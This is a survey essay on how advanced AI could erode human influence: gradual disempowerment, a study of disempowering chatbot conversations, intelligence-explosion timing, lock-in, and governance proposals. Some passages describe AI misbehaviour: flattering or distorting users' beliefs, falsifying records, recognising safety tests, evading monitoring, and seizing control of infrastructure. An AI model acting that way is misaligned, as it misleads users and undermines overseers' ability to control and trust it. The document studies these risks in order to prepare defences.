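A stronger reply is that new companies don't have to wait for old ones to change. Suppose an established insurer needs ten years to reorganise around AI. A new insurer with twenty employees and thousands of AI agents could take its customers within three years. Adoption would then depend on how fast customers switch, although regulators could still delay the new insurer by withholding a licence. Slow change within organisations also gives little protection against an AI that escapes its developer's control, because it doesn't need customers.

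I think the evidence from 2026 supports Kapoor and colleagues' view of the pace of change so far. But if each step in adopting AI makes the next more attractive, slow adoption only delays a loss of human influence.

### What people's work buys them

*Gradual disempowerment* is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture, without any coordinated takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

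Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers have received about 60% of output for more than a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and they can pay for it because someone wants the work they do. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money goes to whoever supplies the AI. People then have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

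Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do harder ones. A calculator does sums, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI could eventually do both. Firms that kept people in charge would then lose business to firms that didn't, and young people would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI might soon have.

Wages could rise before they fall. Kulveit and colleagues show this with a simplified model inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. If AI learns to do nine tenths of an accountant's job, each accountant can serve ten times as many clients and may earn more. But as AI takes over more occupations, people crowd into the remaining tasks, and wages collapse before AI can do everything.

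People might still live well on dividends or government payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. The paper calls this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy, even though entertainment might be almost free.

### Culture without human carriers

Beliefs, customs, art and other parts of culture compete for people's attention, and harmful ideas often spread. But until now every idea has needed people to pass it on, so a belief that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AIs can write, recommend and pass on ideas to one another, a harmful ideology could outlast the human communities it destroys.

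AI could also speed up the competition between ideas. People took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and they would have less time to learn to resist a propaganda campaign that AI rewrote every day. Many people may welcome AI into their lives because it offers patience and affection that they can't easily get from others.

Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, models from other companies now behave similarly. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through public writing, but because people did most of the spreading, it is weak evidence that such a culture could exist without them.

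### A state that lives on AI profits

Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. This gives even dictators a reason to avoid angering everyone, since soldiers can refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to a *rentier state*, one funded by sources such as oil revenue. Such a state depends less on its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

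Suppose a country's only revenue is a 30% tax on wages and AI profits. Over some years, AI takes over most of the work. The figures below are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 billion | $200 billion |
| AI profits | $100 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Tax revenue | $210 billion | $660 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 86% | 9% |
| Tax on wages lost if a tenth of workers strike for a year | $18 billion | $6 billion |
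| Extra tax from schooling that raises wages by 5% | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| Extra tax from power stations that raise AI profits by 5% | $1.5 billion | $30 billion |

Suppose the schooling and the power stations each cost the government $5 billion. Before the change, schooling more than pays for itself and the power stations lose money. Afterwards, the reverse is true. A strike costs the government 8.6% of its revenue before the change and 0.9% after it.

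Citizens needn't be poorer. The government could pay them the entire $400 billion they have lost in wages and still have $260 billion left, more than its entire previous budget. But two thirds of their income would then come from a state that hardly relied on them.

AI could weaken the other checks too. Automated police don't refuse orders, and an AI that predicts protests could help a government prevent them. If AI also drafts and interprets laws, they may become too complicated for citizens to follow without AI.

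### How each loss makes the others worse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between companies, the state and public opinion can work against people as easily as for them. The state may therefore fail to restrain companies, and public opinion may fail to restrain the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could similarly lobby for laws that make replacing them easier, then use the extra profit to lobby again.

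Using one institution to repair another can also shift the problem. In the example above, redistribution replaces lost wages but makes citizens dependent on the government. Rules against manipulative AI content would protect culture but give officials more power over what people read. Giving voters more direct control would restrain officials but make the state more vulnerable to any influence AI had on voters' opinions.

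### Votes and shares without work

People don't need a wage to vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy. If voters tax AI profits and can still remove their government, they might keep control long after most jobs have gone.

These examples don't fully test the argument, because Norway still needs human workers, police and officials, and retired people live among others who work. If a government no longer needed people to do these jobs, it would lose much less by cancelling an election. The law would then protect voters only if the AI systems that enforced it obeyed the law rather than whoever gave them orders. Developers could perhaps build automated police that refuse illegal commands, as human officers can, but a government that wanted obedience would have little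 reason to buy them.

Ownership is another possible safeguard, because people who own AI companies receive the profits and can replace the managers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who doubts that owning capital is enough during rapid technological growth. England's landowners, for example, began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

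Owners can also lose their share of capital without anyone taking it. Suppose people own 90% of all capital, and AI-run companies with no human owner hold the other 10%. Both earn a 10% return each year, but people spend half of what they earn while the companies reinvest everything. After about 47 years, the companies own half of all capital, although people are ten times as rich as at the start. A law that prevents AIs from owning themselves would rule this out. But most people own little capital, so even perfectly secure property rights would leave them dependent on votes and other laws for protection.

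### Whether faithful AI is enough

Suppose every AI does exactly what its user intends. A manager asks how to cut costs, and the AI correctly advises replacing the staff with AI. A minister asks for fewer disruptive protests, and the AI identifies the organisers before they can gather a crowd. Neither AI is misaligned, but the workers and protesters still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions isn't enough to preserve human influence. Companies and countries would also still compete, and competition would favour those that hand over the most decisions to AI.

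Faithful AI would still help considerably. Citizens could use their own AI delegates to read legislation, negotiate for them and warn them when they were losing influence. More importantly, people would still be directing the AI. The result might be rule by the few people who controlled the most AI, which would be terrible for everyone else, but humans could still change course. All humans would lose control only if the AI's work became too fast or complicated for even its owners to direct, and a faithful AI should tell them when that was happening.

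If AI systems faithfully serve their owners, extinction by this route is much less likely, because the owners need food, air and water too. In 2024, Andrew Critch, whose story of automated companies ends in extinction, put the probability of a gradual handover that kills everyone at 50%. The argument about incentives doesn't by itself support a probability that high.

### Resistance and breakdown

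In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He points out that they contain many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that counteract them. Workers have sometimes resisted new technology. Textile workers in England smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck over AI in 2023. AI also threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were.

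People who expect superintelligence might resist it before it exists. They might protest, pass laws or start a conflict that changes how AI develops, just as a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička calls such a break in society a "social singularity", and it could prevent the technological singularity.

Countries may also take different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. Jedlička thinks these differences make a uniform, worldwide loss of influence unlikely.

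This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that people would win. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. Some countries may limit AI, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they could fall behind those that don't. Resistance probably has the best chance while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

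The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose account both papers summarise, describes how smaller harms could gradually accumulate and weaken society until some event brings it down. Her "perfect storm" combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. For instance, years of convincing fake videos might leave people unwilling to believe official warnings. A cyberattack on the power grid that a trusting society would have survived could then cause panic and looting.

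In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, the grid may work better than ever while people have less and less say over what the electricity is used for. Measures of accidents and attacks might detect Kasirzadeh's route early but miss Kulveit's entirely.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal loss of control in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it gives someone false beliefs, replaces their moral judgements, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for these effects, from none to severe.

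Of the three problems, the most common in severe form was potential distortion of reality, such as confirming a user's belief in a plot against them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

Rates were much higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In some conversations, the AI wrote romantic messages word for word and told the user when to send them.

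The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that seemed to go against their values. Some of the latter had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Both figures are probably too low, since most people don't return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

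Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, that is a loose standard for measuring something so rare. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the model wrongly rated one in twenty of those as severe, these errors alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05%.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems more favourably than average. Training models on such ratings could therefore encourage the problems. However, an Anthropic model that scores answers for training neither favoured nor discouraged them on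 360 test prompts.

This supports one part of the argument about culture, because it suggests that people sometimes like AI that leads them astray. It provides little evidence about whether humanity is losing control of its institutions. Someone could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values, and so count as empowered in this study, while having no job, no vote and no influence. The researchers suggest that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI distorts the teams' values, then more and more important work will reflect values nobody holds, but they didn't test this. Two of the four researchers also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the studies are not fully independent.

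### Compared with a sudden takeover

A gradual loss of influence would give more warning than a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of output that AI earns, the share of major company decisions it makes and the complexity of new laws. But much of the evidence could look like good news, such as faster growth, less crime and, for a time, higher wages. Before a sudden takeover, the clearest signs might appear in safety tests, which a model may recognise as tests, or inside a single company.

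People could easily reverse the early steps of a gradual loss of influence. A firm that dislikes its AI purchasing agent can hire a human buyer instead. Twenty years later, there may be no trained buyers left, and a country that returned to human labour might fall behind its rivals. The loss could become irreversible without any single step making it so, and people might never see a clear moment to stop. In a sudden takeover, people could switch the AI off before it gained control, but probably not afterwards.

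Gradual disempowerment requires only AI that is cheaper or better than people at most of what they do, and institutions that respond by adopting it. A takeover also requires at least one AI that seeks power over people and can defeat attempts to stop it. Selection among agents could make gradual disempowerment worse, but it could happen without any hostile AI.

The gradual route could also make a takeover easier. An AI that wanted to take over today would have to seize control of power stations, banks and armies. If people had already put AI in charge of them, it could just stop following instructions.

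## Planning before the speed is known

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will surpass people, and they also disagree about how long the transition would take. Governments and companies can't wait for the answer, because some safeguards take years to build.

In a gradual transition, people can learn from failures. If an AI agent falsifies its company's records, the developer can retrain it, other companies can check their own agents, and lawmakers can write a rule before much more capable agents arrive. In a sudden transition, the more capable agents arrive before anyone has worked out what went wrong, so only the safeguards already in place can help.

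### A safeguard that takes two years to build

Suppose a government wants an inspection centre where experts test the most capable AI models before companies use them. Hiring staff, building secure computers and designing the tests takes two years. The table shows when the centre would be ready.

| When work starts | Six-month transition | Five-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the transition | At the start | At the start |
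| One year before | Six months after it ends | One year in |
| When it begins | 18 months after it ends | Two years in |
| Halfway through | 21 months after it ends | Six months before it ends |

If the government starts when a five-year transition begins, it has a centre after two years. It can then find out what the tests miss, spend two more years on a better version, and use that version for the last year. The six-month transition ends before the first version is ready.

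Waiting for clear evidence uses up part of this time. Suppose the evidence becomes clear when a fraction $f$ of the transition has passed. If the transition lasts $T$ years and the safeguard takes $L$ years to build, it is ready before the end only if

$(1-f)\,T \ge L$

With $L = 2$, a government that waits for evidence arriving halfway through the transition is betting that it will last at least four years.

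Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Suppose the centre costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage in a sudden transition, but is useless otherwise. Building it early would then save money on average if the chance of a sudden transition is above 2%. But this calculation leaves out some risks. By the time the tests are needed, the kind of AI they were designed for may no longer be in use, and people who have paid for one false alarm may ignore the next warning.

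A government can often take a cheaper first step. If the design, hiring and permits take a year and cost $100 million, it could do those now and build the rest when evidence appears. The remaining work takes one year, so evidence that appears halfway through the transition would come early enough if the transition lasts at least two years.

Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also find that plans for the harder scenarios often produce tools that work in the easier ones.

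### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse ask what else people should prepare for. They argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To show what that would be like, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 passing ten times as fast. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that he and the others would have chosen a much riskier course with only 24 hours to decide.

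If technology advanced ten times faster, people would still think and act at their normal speed. The effect would be like keeping technology at its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If people sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner.

The forecast relies on the growth of AI labour. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and in early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI's total cognitive labour was growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once AI's labour was about as large as humanity's, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, which needs slow experiments. The "century in a decade" is therefore an average, and the forecast could be too high if most of the technologies that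 matter need slow experiments.

Many people who expect superintelligence think that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand today, for example, will add little if AI soon does it much better. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also mostly leave nanotechnology for later, because it will probably arrive late in the process.

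Other problems arise before AI can help with them. A political leader might use AI of only moderate ability to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence couldn't easily restore the balance of power, because it would be working for that leader. AI could also damage public debate before anyone has AI good enough to repair it.

The chance to address some problems comes well before the problems themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of space law. The main treaty has lasted almost 60 years nearly unchanged, and countries are likely to make major new agreements by around 2027. Those agreements could decide who may claim resources in space long before anyone can mine them. Treaties also take years to negotiate. Politicians serve terms of several years, so whoever is in office when a six-month transition begins will probably still be in office when it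 ends.

A deal to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of controlling everything, and values power in proportion to the square root of its share. A guaranteed 20% share is worth about 0.45 to it, but a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2, so it would accept the guaranteed share. If it then won the race, keeping everything would be worth 1, and it would regret the deal. Such a deal therefore needs a way to bind the winner, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard.

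People can also prepare to use AI's help when it comes. In 2025, American and British civil servants who worked on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. If changing the rules on access takes a year, these officials could go through a six-month transition without the tools that everyone else has.

### Why a few years could matter for centuries

*Lock-in* is a state in which particular values or power holders become very hard to change. A dictator with an automated army wouldn't depend on soldiers who might refuse orders. The dictator could also save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing the government's AI staff with fresh copies. Democracies could cause lock-in too. For example, two countries might have AI systems enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it.

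A government with a 30% chance of losing power in any decade has about a 3% chance of lasting a century. If automated police and officials cut the risk to 1% a decade, that chance rises to about 90%. Anyone planning for the next hundred years should then care a great deal about who is in power when the risk falls, because later attempts to change course would probably fail.

Nobody has built a system like this, and rivals, hackers or technical faults might still bring such a government down. Surveillance that finds dissidents can also find people who are planning a coup or making a biological weapon. But the chance of lock-in is a reason to postpone decisions that can't be reversed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people have time to decide, with AI's help, how to share the space outside it.

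Lock-in doesn't require a sudden transition, since gradual disempowerment could also become irreversible.

### Four strategies, and what happens if the planner is wrong

Most proposals for governments and AI companies combine four strategies. Each has a different weakness if the transition is faster or slower than planners expected.

| Strategy | If the transition is faster than expected | If it is slower than expected |
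|---|---|---|
| Keep options open | Only options that are ready to use help | Some of the money goes to options nobody needs |
| Measure and report acceleration | Warnings may come too late | People can use the results to correct their plans |
| Agree on limits to capability | The limits still apply, if companies test often enough | Companies may not reach the limits for years |
| Pause | A pause buys time, if countries can start one quickly | People wait longer for AI's benefits |

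**Keeping options open.** In September 2026, RAND proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). RAND describes seven possible strategies, including dominating AI development, developing AI jointly with China, halting its development worldwide, and building remote settlements that could survive a catastrophe. The best choice depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth building, whether countries can cooperate to restrain it, and whether one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

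RAND therefore wants the government to pay for measures that keep several strategies possible, such as emergency plans and technology for checking whether other countries are obeying an agreement. A country without that technology can't safely join a worldwide halt. Jack Clark mainly argues that these preparations would take a lot of money, and that the United States now spends almost entirely on developing AI faster.

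The main objection is that preparing for some options makes others harder to carry out. If the United States visibly prepares to suppress China's AI programme, China will be less willing to develop AI jointly. Another RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), gets around part of this problem. It concentrates on avoiding a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. But greater resilience doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

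Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Chan and colleagues would require companies to report similar figures and to let auditors work inside the company. Ord proposes that companies report generation times, which would add a direct sign of whether the feedback loop is getting shorter.

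Sarma and colleagues want planners to decide in advance which readings would make them change course. One trigger they suggest is AI automating more than half of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass half in January 2027. If it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it would pass half about six weeks after the August figure. One company's figure for lightly supervised work isn't exactly what the trigger measures, but it shows that the trigger could come soon after an early reading. If a government waited for the trigger before starting its two-year inspection centre, the centre would be ready in time only if the rest of the transition were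 slow.

Reports can also be hard to check. Even people who saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment could interpret much of it in several plausible ways. Companies have reason not to report alone, because their rivals and regulators would learn from the figures. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest common standards, and warn that annual assessments would be too slow.

Measurement also makes a *speed limit* possible, a maximum rate at which AI may improve. Chan and colleagues propose one. So does Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a list of principles for legislation discussed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ord mentions a limit on the increase in capability per month. A limit of 10% a month would allow only about a threefold improvement in a year, however many generations a company produced, but it requires an agreed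 scale for capability. A minimum time between generations wouldn't be enough. If the minimum were three months, AI could still improve 10,000-fold in a year if each generation were ten times as capable as the last.

**Agreeing on limits.** On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and loosen the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. They don't consider alignment alone enough. They warn that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

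A week earlier, the news report *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Jakub Pachocki's idea for measuring this. He would use *perplexity*, which shows how well a model, before its later training, predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often express the same thing as *loss*, which is also lower for better models.

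Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Altman and Brockman four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary by oaoage, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

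| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Companies could also change a model's loss by adjusting its training or the format of the test. A limit on loss might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which Jared Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

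Limits based on capability have the advantage of applying whether AI reaches them in 2027 or 2040. But even with better measures, a company that tests a model only after training may find that the model is already far past a limit. Someone also has to judge when safety methods are good enough to raise a limit. If the companies judge this themselves, the ones nearest the limit will gain most from raising it.

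**Pausing.** An 18-month pause at the start of the six-month transition would give the government just enough time to finish its inspection centre. The AI Futures Project recommends a much longer delay. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, describes a future in which countries put off superintelligence until 2040.

Some countries might secretly keep developing AI during a pause, so Chan and colleagues want verification tools ready beforehand. Computers could also accumulate during the pause. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If the supply kept growing at that rate through a two-year pause, the first training run afterwards could use 20 times as much compute as the last one before it. To prevent that jump, countries would have to restrict chips as well or lift the pause in steps.

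If the transition would have been slow anyway, a pause may add little safety while delaying new medicines. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting an intelligence explosion earlier instead, so that it spreads over more years and its fastest period is easier to manage. An earlier start would lower the peak speed only if it stretched out the process, and it would leave less time to prepare beforehand.

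### Smith's objection to planning around an explosion

The economist Noah Smith suggested in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion might be the wrong frame for discussing AI safety. He wrote that almost every discussion of the subject he came across in San Francisco or on technology blogs was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion.

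Even without an intelligence explosion, terrorists could use AI to design a virus, and people could gradually lose influence over their institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. Such drones would be just as deadly if they took twenty years to develop instead of two. Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely might wrongly conclude that there is little to prepare for.

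Speed still determines which responses are possible. With twenty years' warning, governments could develop defences against the drones and see how well they worked. Ord adds that self-improving AI might speed up creating risks more than reducing them. It could also bring larger jumps between models, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does.

Smith's objection is strongest against plans that make sense only if there is an explosion. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. Stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases would help against an AI-designed virus however fast AI progresses, and against a natural virus too. A ready-made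 agreement to pause is much more useful if progress could suddenly accelerate.

### Plans for one system and plans for many agents

If one AI system is likely to end up far ahead, planners have to make sure it has acceptable goals and decide who may give it orders. They may also try to stop anyone from getting that far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which states sabotage the projects of a rival that seeks AI dominance.

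Sabotage works only if states notice the bid in time. In a six-month transition inside one company's data centres, they might notice too late, or attack on a mistaken suspicion. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. Root's (2026) game-theory study for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

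A large lead could also be useful, because a leader two years ahead could spend 18 months on safety and still be in front. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading power might build such a lead for this purpose and promise to share the benefits with the others. This plan depends on the leader keeping its promise. Larsen and colleagues propose almost the opposite, a plan in which AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, while each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's AI computers. That would require preventing dangerous uses by those companies.

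Suppose 50 companies each have a 98% chance of getting through a year without a serious AI failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 avoid one is only 36%, so a plan for many agents has to keep failures from spreading. A single system with the same odds has a 98% chance of avoiding failure, but if it does fail, there may be nothing strong enough to stop it, so a plan for one system has to prevent the first failure.

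Keeping failures from spreading requires a good deal of ordinary law. Courts need a way to trace an agent to its owner and decide who pays for the damage. Countries need to agree whether to hand over a rogue agent that has moved onto computers within their borders. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people have given these questions very little thought. They also warn against simply extending human rules to AI. For example, if every copy of an AI had a vote, the AIs that copied themselves fastest would win elections.

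The choice between seeking a lead and cooperating also depends on how much time there seems to be. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* concludes that cooperation works best when timelines are long and alignment is fairly easy, and that seeking a lead becomes more viable when timelines are short. If a country mistakenly expects a sudden transition and races for a lead, its rivals have reason to race as well. The race could help make the transition sudden, and it leaves everyone less time to reach an agreement.
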